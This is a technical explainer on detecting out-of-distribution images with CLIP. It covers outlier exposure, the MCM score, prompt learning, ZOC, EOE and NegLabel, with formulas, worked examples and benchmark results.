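# Negative labels and negative prompts for outlier detection with vision-language models

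## What outliers, outlier exposure and CLIP are

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of a classifier's classes. An image classifier always returns a class from a fixed list, so a network with the classes cat, dog and horse assigns a photograph of a kettle to one of them, often with high confidence. Images that belong to a listed class are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called out-of-distribution (OOD) or outliers. A system that detects outliers can pass them to a person, or return control of a self-driving car to its driver, instead of acting on a wrong label.

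The older method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier on images from outside its classes. From 2021 on, models that compare images with text, especially CLIP, let researchers detect outliers without those images.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Most detectors compute a score S(x) for an image x, higher for images that look more like ID images, and compare it with a threshold γ. If S(x) ≥ γ, the detector accepts the image and the classifier names its class. Otherwise, the detector rejects the image as an outlier. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute S. The simplest score, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), is the largest of the classifier's softmax probabilities, which cover the ID classes and add up to 1. This maximum softmax probability tends to be lower for outliers than for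 ID images that the classifier labels correctly.

The right threshold depends on how serious it is to miss an outlier, so researchers report two metrics that don't require that judgment. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, and chance level is 50%. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so a lower value is better.

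Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 outliers. Eighteen of the ID images score 0.80 or more, one scores 0.50 and one scores 0.35. The outliers score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65. Pairing each ID image with each outlier gives 100 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the ID image scores higher. That happens in all 90 pairs with the eighteen high-scoring images, three pairs with the image at 0.50 and two with the image at 0.35, so AUROC is 95%. To accept 19 of the 20 ID images, the threshold must be 0.50. Two of the five outliers score above it, so FPR95 is 40%. In general, a few badly scored images can raise FPR95 a lot while barely changing AUROC.

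### Outlier exposure

Ordinary training does nothing to push the maximum softmax probability down for unfamiliar images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a term to the training loss that does:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U;f(x'))\big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's softmax output, and the first part is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. The second part is computed on auxiliary outliers x′. H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′) is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U over the k classes to the network's output. It is smallest when every class gets probability 1/k. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when one class gets 91% and the others get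 1% each. The weight λ was 0.5 in the image experiments, which left classification accuracy almost unchanged.

Outlier exposure raised average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small photographs, and from 64.9% to 92.2% for one trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The auxiliary outliers and the test outliers came from different datasets. For example, a classifier of house numbers got better at rejecting emojis when its only auxiliary outliers were photographs of natural scenes. This matters because nobody can list in advance what inputs a deployed system will receive.

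Comparing these results with later ones can mislead, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the invented example, catching all five outliers means rejecting every image that scores 0.65 or lower, which includes two of the twenty ID images, or 10%. The definition used in the CLIP literature gives an FPR95 of 40% for the same scores.

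*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that people have to scrape, curate or download the outliers for this method. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), Liang, Li and Srikant had already objected to training on outliers at all, because there are countless possible outliers. The emoji result is a fair answer to that objection, but only if the outliers are well chosen. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images distorted with noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Images from a generative network helped much less than real ones. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Quantity mattered little, since 50,000 images did almost as well as a far larger pool.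 People therefore need to find varied, realistic images and exclude any that overlap with the test data.

### CLIP and its narrow band of similarities

CLIP is a model from OpenAI with two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The training is contrastive, meaning it raises the cosine similarity of real pairs and lowers it for wrong ones. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of an image and a text, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. N was 32,768, so each batch had about a billion wrong combinations.

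To classify an image with CLIP, one puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting texts, and picks the one most similar to the image. ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet used here, has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. The best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. Class names can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird), but a new task needs only a new list of words, which can include words that are not classes of the task. Most methods for replacing outlier images rely on being able to add such words.

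CLIP also changes the meaning of "outlier", because its training data cover so much that few everyday objects are new to it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an outlier as an image that belongs to none of the ID classes the user lists. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is an outlier even if CLIP's training set contained many captioned images of wolves.

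Similarities become probabilities through a softmax with a temperature τ. If s_i(x) is the similarity between image x and class name i, then

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

where K is the number of ID classes. The temperature matters because CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow band. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, give typical values of about 0.3 for an image and a matching text and about 0.1 for a mismatch. Take 1,000 class names, one at 0.3 and the rest at 0.1. At τ = 1 the right name gets a probability of 0.12%, against 0.10% for a blind guess. At τ = 0.01 the difference of 0.2 becomes 20 in the exponent, and the right name gets practically all of the probability. Radford and colleagues let training set the temperature, starting from 0.07 and with 0.01 as the floor.

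### The MCM score

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, carried the maximum softmax probability over to CLIP. Their maximum concept matching (MCM) score is the largest of the probabilities above:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

It needs the names of the ID classes and nothing else: no training and no ID images, except for some to set the threshold.

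They use τ = 1, even though it leaves the scores close to an even spread. In their test with 100 ID classes, the threshold was about 0.011, and an even spread gives 0.010. But detection depends only on the order of the scores, which the temperature can change. At a low temperature the score reflects how far the best name leads its closest rival, while at τ = 1 it reflects, roughly, how far the best name leads the average. For example, if a husky photograph has similarity 0.30 with both "husky" and "malamute" and 0.10 with 998 other names, and an outlier has 0.24 with its nearest name and 0.15 with the other 999, then at τ = 0.01 the outlier wrongly scores higher than the husky, 0.89 to 0.50. At τ = 1 the husky scores higher, 0.00122 to 0.00109.

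One could also drop the softmax and use the highest similarity directly as the score, but this discards the comparison with the other names. On ImageNet-1k, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 69.08% without the softmax and 42.74% with it. On an easy task, telling car models from outliers that are not cars, both versions had an FPR95 below 0.1%. Ming and colleagues also prove that the softmax cannot raise the false positive rate when τ exceeds a certain bound, which they estimated at 0.65 for one pair of datasets. The proof assumes that an outlier's similarities are nearly even across the ID names, which is plausible for a picture of a forest but less so for an animal that resembles one of the classes. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses MCM as a strong baseline for medical images, treats the right temperature as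 dependent on the dataset rather than fixed at τ = 1.

MCM's weakness is that it compares an image only with the ID names. The probabilities over those names must add up to 1, so an image of a wolf can raise the score of "dog" because "wolf" is not an option. This does little harm when the list of names is short. When the ID classes were ten from ImageNet and the outliers came from twenty similar classes, such as wolf against dog, MCM let through only 5% of the outliers. But its average FPR95 against the usual outlier sets rose from 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes to 32.58% with 100 and 42.74% with all 1,000.

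Ming and colleagues see using only ID names as an advantage, because users often can't say what the outliers will be. Jiang and colleagues object that MCM makes no use of what CLIP has learned about other words. A method might address both concerns by adding other words without guessing which outliers will appear, but whether this helps has to be tested. MCM remains the common baseline, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still builds on its score and threshold rule.

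### Learning the prompt

The wording around a class name affects CLIP's accuracy more than one would expect. On one dataset of objects, adding the word "a" before the name gained more than five percentage points. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the search for good wording with training. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), feeds the text encoder a sequence

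$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\cdots[V]_M[\text{CLASS}_i]$$

in which each [V] is a vector of the same size as a word embedding (512 numbers) but need not correspond to any real word. CLIP's own weights stay fixed. Training shows the model a few labelled ID images, computes the cross-entropy of its predictions, and passes the gradient back through the text encoder to adjust the vectors alone. With M = 16 and one context for all classes, that comes to 8,192 trainable numbers. A second version learns a separate context for each class, which suits some tasks with finely divided classes.

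With 16 images per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 on satellite images. However, *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that the learned context overfits its training classes and carries over poorly to other classes of the same dataset, which matters for any task centred on unfamiliar classes. Better classification also does not guarantee better rejection of outliers. In *LoCoOp*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the MCM score to CoOp's prompts on ImageNet-1k. With one training image per class, average FPR95 was 44.81%, slightly worse than the 42.82% they obtained from CLIP without training. With 16 images per class, it fell to 36.83%.

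### Zero-shot, few-shot and fully trained

Papers classify detectors by how many ID images they use. The survey by Miyai and colleagues defines zero-shot detection as detection that uses no ID images, in training or afterwards, but it allows training on other data. Both MCM, which involves no training, and CLIPN, which trains an additional text encoder on a large auxiliary dataset, are therefore zero-shot. Zero-shot methods can differ greatly in how much computation and other data they use. Few-shot detection uses a few labelled images per ID class, usually between 1 and 16. Fully trained detection uses the whole ID training set, which for ImageNet-1k means more than a thousand images per class.

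Training on more ID data does not always give better results. The LoCoOp paper argues that fully trained methods risk damaging what CLIP learned in its original training. Zero-shot methods, on the other hand, may suffer from a mismatch between CLIP's training images and the task's images. Few-shot methods aim to limit both problems.

### The usual test

Most of the methods report results on a test from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). ImageNet-1k supplies the ID images, and four other collections supply the outliers. Huang and Li chose a dataset with many classes because more classes make outliers harder to detect. For a conventional network, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability rose from 17.34% with 50 ImageNet classes to 76.94% with 1,000. From three of the outlier collections, they hand-picked categories that ImageNet-1k lacks and then drew images at random. The last two columns below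 give the MCM scores that Ming and colleagues measured with CLIP-B/16, the mid-sized version of CLIP that most later papers also use.

| Outlier set | Content | Images | FPR95 of MCM | AUROC of MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene categories | 10,000 | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 44.69% | 89.77% |
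| Textures | the whole collection of surface patterns | 5,640 | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| Average | | | 42.74% | 90.77% |

When a paper gives one number for "ImageNet-1k", it is normally the average over the four sets. Small differences in that number are not reliable. The LoCoOp paper reports an FPR95 of 42.82% for MCM, and Jiang and colleagues report 43.93% with the same version of CLIP, so two runs of one method can differ by more than a point. The outliers are also fairly easy to detect, since a forest or a woven pattern has little in common with most ImageNet classes. Later work found further faults in the test.

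### What can stand in for outlier images

A conventional classifier takes only images, so outlier exposure has to use images. CLIP also accepts text, and its image encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image as well as one for the whole image. Researchers have drawn substitutes for the missing outliers from both text and patch vectors.

The most direct substitutes for real outliers are words. NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, takes thousands of dictionary words that lie far from the ID class names and adds them as negative labels, so that an outlier can match one of them instead of an ID class. CLIPN uses negated text. It trains a separate text encoder to represent "no" prompts, which state that an image does not contain a given thing. Related methods learn negative prompts for "not this class" from labelled ID images. LoCoOp uses parts of the ID images as outliers during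 prompt learning. It picks patches that do not show the labelled object, such as sky or grass behind a dog, so it needs no extra images.

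## Giving CLIP the names of possible outliers (Fort et al., ZOC and EOE)

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave CLIP the names of the ID and outlier classes, but no images of either. Miyai and colleagues date zero-shot OOD detection from this paper. The approach requires knowing the outlier names. Two later methods, ZOC and EOE, try to guess them. ZOC generates words from each test image, and EOE asks a language model for classes that look like the ID classes.

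### Detection with known names

CLIP compares the image with every name on both lists, and a single softmax turns all the similarities into probabilities. The score is the share that falls on the ID names:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i\in\text{ID}}p_i(x)$$

If a picture of a frog matches "frog" on the outlier list, that name gets much of the probability and the score drops. Fort and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

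| ID classes | Outliers | Outlier names added | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the ten class names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the hundred class names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The best earlier method had reached about 85% on the first pair, which is hard because the two datasets have similar classes, such as "truck" and "pickup truck". For the house numbers, one general word was enough. Negation gave worse results than the ID names alone. When the second list was the ID names with "the opposite of" in front, AUROC was 61.37% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 71.89% for the reverse.

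The two values of 94.68% are equal because the probabilities on the two lists add up to 1, so swapping the roles of the datasets only changes each score from s to 1 − s. CLIP is sorting images between two known lists here, and an image that belongs on neither list could be assigned to either one.

Known names are therefore an oracle, meaning information that a deployed system would not normally have. Fort and colleagues have in mind applications where people know the names or descriptions of likely outliers but have no images of them. For example, the maker of a bird-identification app can guess that users will also photograph squirrels. But a test that gives CLIP the exact list of test outliers measures how well CLIP can use the right names, without showing where those names would come from.

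The summed score also becomes sensitive to temperature when the lists are long. For example, there might be 1,000 ID names and 50 outlier names, with a similarity of 0.3 for the right name and 0.1 for all the others. At τ = 1, an ID image scores 0.9524 and an outlier 0.9522, because about 95% of the probability goes to the ID names whatever the image shows. Real similarities vary from name to name, which can easily change the score by more than 0.0002. At τ = 0.01, the ID image scores almost 1 and the outlier almost 0. A poor result with true names on ImageNet-1k could therefore be due to the temperature rather than the names.

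### Detection with a few outlier images

Fort and colleagues also tried exposure to very few real outlier images. They took a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection than ImageNet-1k. They trained it further on CIFAR-100, then fitted a linear classifier to its output vectors. The classifier's 110 classes were the 100 ID classes and the ten outlier classes of CIFAR-10. They repeated the few outlier images often enough to keep the classes roughly balanced. The score was again the total probability of the ID classes.

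Without any outliers, the same network reached an AUROC of 96.23%, using a score based on the distance to the ID classes. One image per outlier class, ten images in all, raised this to 98.70%, and ten per class raised it to 99.46%. Without the further training on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was only 88.73% with one image per class, and 97.70% even with 100 per class. According to Fort and colleagues, further training gathers the images of each class into tight clusters, so a few outliers are enough to show where the boundary should be.

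For comparison, the researchers scored about 96% when they did a somewhat easier version of the task by hand, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of both datasets. They also applied the method to bacterial DNA, where the pretrained model was much weaker. There, 100 examples per outlier class raised AUROC from about 77% to 88%.

These experiments make a stronger assumption than the original outlier exposure did. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on outliers from one dataset and tested on others. Here the ten images come from the same ten classes as the test outliers, so they give the model advance information about those outliers, just as the class names do. The setting is realistic when a team keeps retraining its model and adds each outlier it catches, but the results are weak evidence of how well the method would detect new kinds of outliers.

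### ZOC: candidate words from a captioner

Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* that nobody has the list of outlier names in practice. Their method, ZOC, makes a new list for every test image.

They first train a captioner. It is a text decoder with 24 layers that receives the output of CLIP's image encoder and learns to write captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. CLIP's own two encoders stay fixed. At test time the captioner describes the image word by word. The single best caption would contain too few different words, so ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at each position and pools them. CLIP then compares the image with the pooled words and the ID names together, and the score is

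$$S(x)=1-\sum_{y\in\text{ID}}P(y\mid x)$$

This score is the share of probability on the generated words. It equals 1 minus Fort and colleagues' score, so a high value means an outlier.

The generated words don't have to include the correct name for the image. In one example, the ID classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat. The captioner never produces "boat", but the words it does produce fit the image better than the six ID names do, so the score is high.

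Esmaeilpour and colleagues split datasets so that some classes were ID and the rest were outliers. Over five such tests, ZOC averaged an AUROC of 91.0%, against 87.3% for the largest softmax probability over the ID names with the same CLIP, a clear gain for a method that uses no ID images. Their claim that ZOC beats all competitors by a large margin is overstated, because a detector that started from CLIP and trained on labelled ID images averaged 89.9%. That detector beat ZOC on CIFAR-100, with 83.5% to 82.1%, and matched it on Tiny ImageNet.

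None of these tests had more than 20 ID classes. Jiang and colleagues report that ZOC performs poorly on ImageNet-1k, and they suggest that the captioner may not produce useful candidates when there are so many ID classes. The original paper reports an error that shows how this can happen. For an image of the ID class "espresso", the captioner produces "coffee", because captions in MS-COCO tend to use common words. "Coffee" then takes probability away from "espresso", and ZOC can reject an image that it should accept. ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a caption for nearly any of them would contain "dog", which is not one of the class names. Many correct captions would therefore probably count as evidence against ID images. ZOC also requires a lot of computation, since each test image needs its own caption and its own batch of encoded words.

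### EOE: names from a language model

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, generate the names once per task instead of once per image. In their method, EOE, they give the ID class names to a language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) and ask for other things that look similar. The method involves no training and no images. The wording of the prompt depends on the outliers the user expects.

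For far outliers, which have little in common with the ID classes, Cao and colleagues give the model the full list of ID names. They ask it to group the names into broad categories by visual features, then list classes that look like those categories but have no direct relation to them. This grouping makes the method workable with 1,000 classes. For near outliers, they give the model one ID class at a time and ask for visually similar categories from outside its group. Read literally, this prompt would seem to rule out "zebra" as a suggestion for "horse", although they use that pair to explain what a near outlier is. For what they call fine-grained detection, where ID classes and outliers are all, say, bird species, they ask for species missing from the list.

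EOE asks a language model for 500 names for far and fine-grained outliers, and for three names per ID class for near outliers. A string comparison removes guesses that repeat an ID name. EOE queries the model three times and averages the results to reduce the effect of chance.

Let p_i(x) be the softmax probability of name i at τ = 1, taken over the ID names and the guessed names together. The score is

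$$S_{\text{EOE}}(x)=\max_{i\in\text{ID}}p_i(x)\;-\;\beta\max_{k\in\text{guessed}}p_k(x)$$

The first term is the MCM score with the guessed names added to the denominator. The second is a penalty for resembling the best-matching guessed name, with β = 0.25. Suppose an ID image has similarity 0.30 with its best ID name and 0.20 with its best guessed name, while an outlier has 0.24 and 0.27. Assume also that the denominators are equal. The numerators of the first term are then 1.35 and 1.27, a difference of 0.08. Subtracting the penalty leaves 1.04 and 0.94, a difference of 0.10.

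At this temperature, adding 500 names to the denominator changes the score only a little. On ImageNet-1k, adding the names alone lowered the average FPR95 from MCM's 42.77% to 37.54%. The penalty lowered it further to 30.09%, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the total reduction.

### How close the guesses come to the true names

Cao and colleagues also ran several tests with the true outlier names. Together they are a much larger trial of the oracle than Fort and colleagues' tests on small photographs. The table shows FPR95 for CLIP-B/16, with true-name results for only some of the outlier sets.

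| ID classes | Outliers | MCM | EOE | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist | 30.92% | 12.29% | |
| ImageNet-1k | SUN | 37.59% | 20.40% | |
| ImageNet-1k | Places | 44.71% | 30.16% | 13.24% |
| ImageNet-1k | Textures | 57.85% | 57.53% | 24.29% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 20 similar classes | 5.00% | 4.20% | 0.20% |
| the same 20 classes | the same 10 classes | 17.40% | 13.93% | 0.20% |
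| 100 bird species | 100 other species | 83.58% | 74.74% | 61.23% |
| 98 car models | 98 other models | 83.99% | 76.83% | 58.31% |
| 50 foods | 51 other foods | 43.38% | 37.95% | 11.34% |
| 18 pet breeds | 19 other breeds | 63.92% | 52.55% | 29.17% |

Guessed names help in every row, though barely for Textures. The true texture names cut FPR95 by more than half, so CLIP can recognise the textures and the problem is the guessed names. They probably help so little because a request for classes that look like animals and household objects yields names of more objects rather than words for surface patterns.

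For birds and cars, however, CLIP lets through about 60% of the outliers even with the right names, so a better list could not solve the problem. CLIP does not tell the bird species or the car models apart well enough.

The results with true names are not a strict limit, however. On the car models, CLIPN, which uses a trained "no" encoder instead of guessed names, had an FPR95 of 53.33%, lower than the 58.31% with true names, although the true names had a slightly better AUROC. The oracle results show how well names can work with this version of CLIP and this score. Another score, a better image encoder or training could improve on them.

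On ImageNet-1k as a whole, EOE's average FPR95 of 30.09% was about level with CLIPN's 30.39%, and EOE needed no extra training data. CLIPN did better on fine-grained detection, averaging 56.05% to EOE's 60.52%. EOE improves less on MCM when the outliers are close to ImageNet's own classes. On SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets of such outliers, EOE's average FPR95 was 79.81%, compared with 84.06% for MCM. The improvement was much larger when the ID images were black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. In that test, MCM missed 70.13% of the usual outliers and EOE missed 42.94%.

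### Which parts of EOE matter

Detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked the language model for arbitrary classes, or for classes that look different from the ID classes, instead of visually similar ones. The choice of language model mattered less. In the test with ten ImageNet classes, LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, and Claude 2 both gave a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5. The number of names didn't make a dramatic difference either. On ImageNet-1k, the average FPR95 was 33.36% with 100 names and 30.09% with 500. For near outliers, one name per ID class did slightly better on average than three or ten.

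Results are more sensitive to the penalty weight β. On ImageNet-1k with 500 names, raising β from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced FPR95 on iNaturalist from 12.29% to 7.14% but increased it on Textures from 57.53% to 68.18%. In the test with ten ID classes and one guessed name per class, raising β to 1 increased FPR95 from 7.40% to 60.63%. A strong penalty also lowers the scores of ID images that resemble a guessed name.

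Cao and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to the penalty, which is to reject an image if any guessed name fits it better than every ID name. Their score gives all such images the same lowest value, and in two of three difficult tests its FPR95 was 100%. This means that more than 5% of the ID images matched a guessed name best. The threshold had to drop to the lowest value to accept 95% of ID images, so the detector accepted every image.

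### Do the guesses leak the test set?

GPT-3.5's training text probably includes descriptions of well-known image datasets, so its guesses could include the classes used as test outliers. EOE deletes guesses that match an ID name but not guesses that match a test outlier. The risk of overlap is greatest in the fine-grained tests, where asking for 500 bird species not on a list of 100 will almost certainly return some of the other 100 species in the dataset.

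Cao and colleagues reply that guessing the true outlier classes is unlikely in real use and unnecessary. In the test with ten ImageNet classes, the guesses included "submarine". Images of steam locomotives, an outlier class, matched "submarine" better than any other name on either list, so EOE could reject them. In the reverse test, antelopes matched "giraffe". ZOC's boat is a similar case.

The true-name results support this reply up to a point. If GPT-3.5 had simply reproduced the test classes, EOE should have come close to the oracle, but in most rows it is far off, for example at 13.93% against the oracle's 0.20%. Some overlap is still possible, and counting the guesses that match test classes would give better evidence. The kind of knowledge also matters, because a language model's ability to list real birds would be useful in a bird-identification app too, whereas recalling a benchmark's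 class list would help only on that benchmark.

I find a different leak more worrying, namely the one through the experimenter.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to choose among EOE's three prompts, and that the right choice depends on whether the outliers will be far, near or fine-grained. When they used the far prompt for every task, EOE still beat MCM in most cases, but not all. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also chooses the prompt by outlier type, using the far prompt for common outliers and the near prompt for hard ones. EOE's recommended range for β, 0.25 to 0.5, also rests on results from the test outlier sets. For the 20-class ImageNet ID set, Cao and colleagues removed guessed outlier names whose similarity to an ID name exceeded 85%, because too many ID images would otherwise have matched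 them. These choices are small, but a user facing unknown outliers has no test results to guide them. NegLabel takes its names from a dictionary, so it at least avoids the choice of prompt.

EOE also depends on the language model's knowledge of the ID classes, which may be inadequate for very specialised or new categories. Cao and colleagues suggest first asking the model whether it understands the classes, and using MCM instead if it doesn't. Another option is to describe the unfamiliar classes in the prompt.

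### From names to descriptions and images

A name alone gives little information about what a thing looks like, and some researchers have used longer texts. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* goes back to training on outliers, but uses texts instead of images. In one version, as Yoon (2024) explains in a post for LG AI Research, the language model GPT-3 describes each ID class, and the description with the class name removed becomes an outlier. In another, a captioning model describes ID images, and a filter discards captions too close to the ID data. The paper finds that useful textual outliers are descriptive and close to the ID classes, which agrees with EOE's finding about visual similarity.

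*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) also uses language models for the ID classes. It asks a language model for the visual features that distinguish a class in a photo and adds them to the prompt, in the form "a photo of a {class}, which has {visual features}".

*Vision Also You Need* (2026) criticises the earlier methods for relying too much on text. Its pipeline, MM-OOD, uses a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text. For near outliers, the model proposes possible outliers from ID images and text prompts. For far outliers, the model proposes candidates from text, the pipeline generates images of them, and the model then refines its proposals using both the text and the images. Because the near-outlier branch needs ID images, it is no longer zero-shot, which was one of EOE's advantages.

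## Mining ten thousand negative labels (NegLabel)

NegLabel (Jiang et al., ICLR 2024) starts with tens of thousands of dictionary words and keeps the 10,000 farthest in meaning from the ID class names as negative labels. Unlike EOE, it doesn't need a language model.

The method involves no training and no images. On the usual ImageNet-1k test with CLIP-B/16, it reached an average AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40%, compared with 90.82% and 43.93% for MCM.

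### Choosing the words

The words come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. Jiang and colleagues use only nouns and adjectives, because most other words either have a related noun or adjective or don't name anything specific. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports 79,403 entries in its version of this pool, so NegLabel keeps about one word in eight.

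The selection step, called NegMining, compares texts with texts. CLIP's text encoder turns every candidate word and every ID name into a vector. The distance between a candidate and an ID name is the negative of their cosine similarity. With ImageNet-1k, each candidate has 1,000 such distances, and NegMining reduces them to one number:

$$d_i=\operatorname{percentile}_{\eta}\big\{-\cos(\tilde e_i,e_k)\big\}_{k=1}^{K}$$

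Here ẽ_i is the vector of candidate i, e_k is the vector of ID name k, and η is 0.05, so the formula takes the 5th percentile of the candidate's distances to the ID names. With 1,000 ID names, this is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest name. NegMining ranks all candidates by this distance and keeps the 10,000 with the largest values. The code that Jiang and colleagues released repeats the selection for each new list of ID names.

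At η = 0, a candidate's distance depends only on the nearest ID name. Some ID names are unusual, and a single one could rule out a useful word. Suppose a candidate has a similarity of 0.9 with one ID name and at most 0.5 with the others. Its distance is −0.9 at η = 0, so NegMining would probably drop it. At η = 0.05, its distance is −0.5 or more, so NegMining may keep it.

Because the rule ignores the closest 5% of ID names, NegMining could keep a word that means nearly the same as an ID class. For example, "squeezebox" is nearly a synonym of the ImageNet class "accordion" but is probably close to few other ImageNet names. If NegMining kept it, photographs of accordions would match a negative label. The risk is smaller for dogs, because ImageNet-1k has so many breeds that the name of a breed it lacks is likely to be close to many more than the 50 ID names the rule ignores.

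The choice of percentile makes little difference. Average FPR95 was 26.81% with the nearest name, 25.40% with the 5th percentile, 25.63% with the median and 28.08% with the 95th percentile.

NegLabel chooses words that are far from the ID class names. Comparing words with ID images would be more direct, but a zero-shot method has no ID images. Jiang and colleagues rely on CLIP's training, which brings matching images and texts together, so a word far from "dog" should also be far from pictures of dogs. This doesn't always hold. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet picture of a triceratops that matches the mined label "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, more closely than it matches its own class name.

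### The score

At test time, CLIP compares the image with all the ID names and all the negative labels. The score is the share of the total that falls on the ID names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i(x)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\tilde s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

In this formula, s_i is the similarity to ID name i, s̃_j is the similarity to negative label j, and M is the number of negative labels. Fort and colleagues used the same formula with the true outlier names. NegLabel replaces those names with mined words and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.01.

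An example with two ID names and two negative labels shows how much the temperature matters.

| Image | Similarities with the ID names | Similarities with the negative labels | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.22, 0.25 | 0.993 | 0.504 |
| Outlier | 0.22, 0.20 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.008 | 0.492 |

At τ = 0.01, the ID image's exponents are 30 and 20 for the ID names and 22 and 25 for the negative labels. Dividing every term by e³⁰ leaves 1 and 0.00005 for the ID names, and 0.0003 and 0.0067 for the negative labels. The ID names' share of the total is therefore 1.00005/1.0071, or 0.993. For the outlier, dividing by e²⁷ leaves 0.0067 and 0.0009 for the ID names, and 1 and 0.0025 for the negative labels, so the ID names' share is 0.008.

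At τ = 1, the four terms for the ID image are 1.35, 1.22, 1.25 and 1.28, so the ID names make up only about half the total. As with Fort and colleagues' score, longer lists make the problem worse. When Jiang and colleagues used the true outlier names on the ImageNet-1k test, FPR95 was 64.20% at τ = 1 and 14.69% at τ = 0.01.

It is less clear how precisely the temperature has to be set. Jiang and colleagues list results for temperatures from 0.001 to 10. AUROC falls from 94.21% at 0.01 to 84.83% at 0.025, returns to 93.09% at 0.032, reaches 94.22% at 0.32 and falls again to 87.78% at 1. There is no obvious reason for a smooth score to recover like this. The results from 0.032 to 0.32 also rise through almost the same values as those from 0.001 to 0.01, so some rows may list the wrong temperature.

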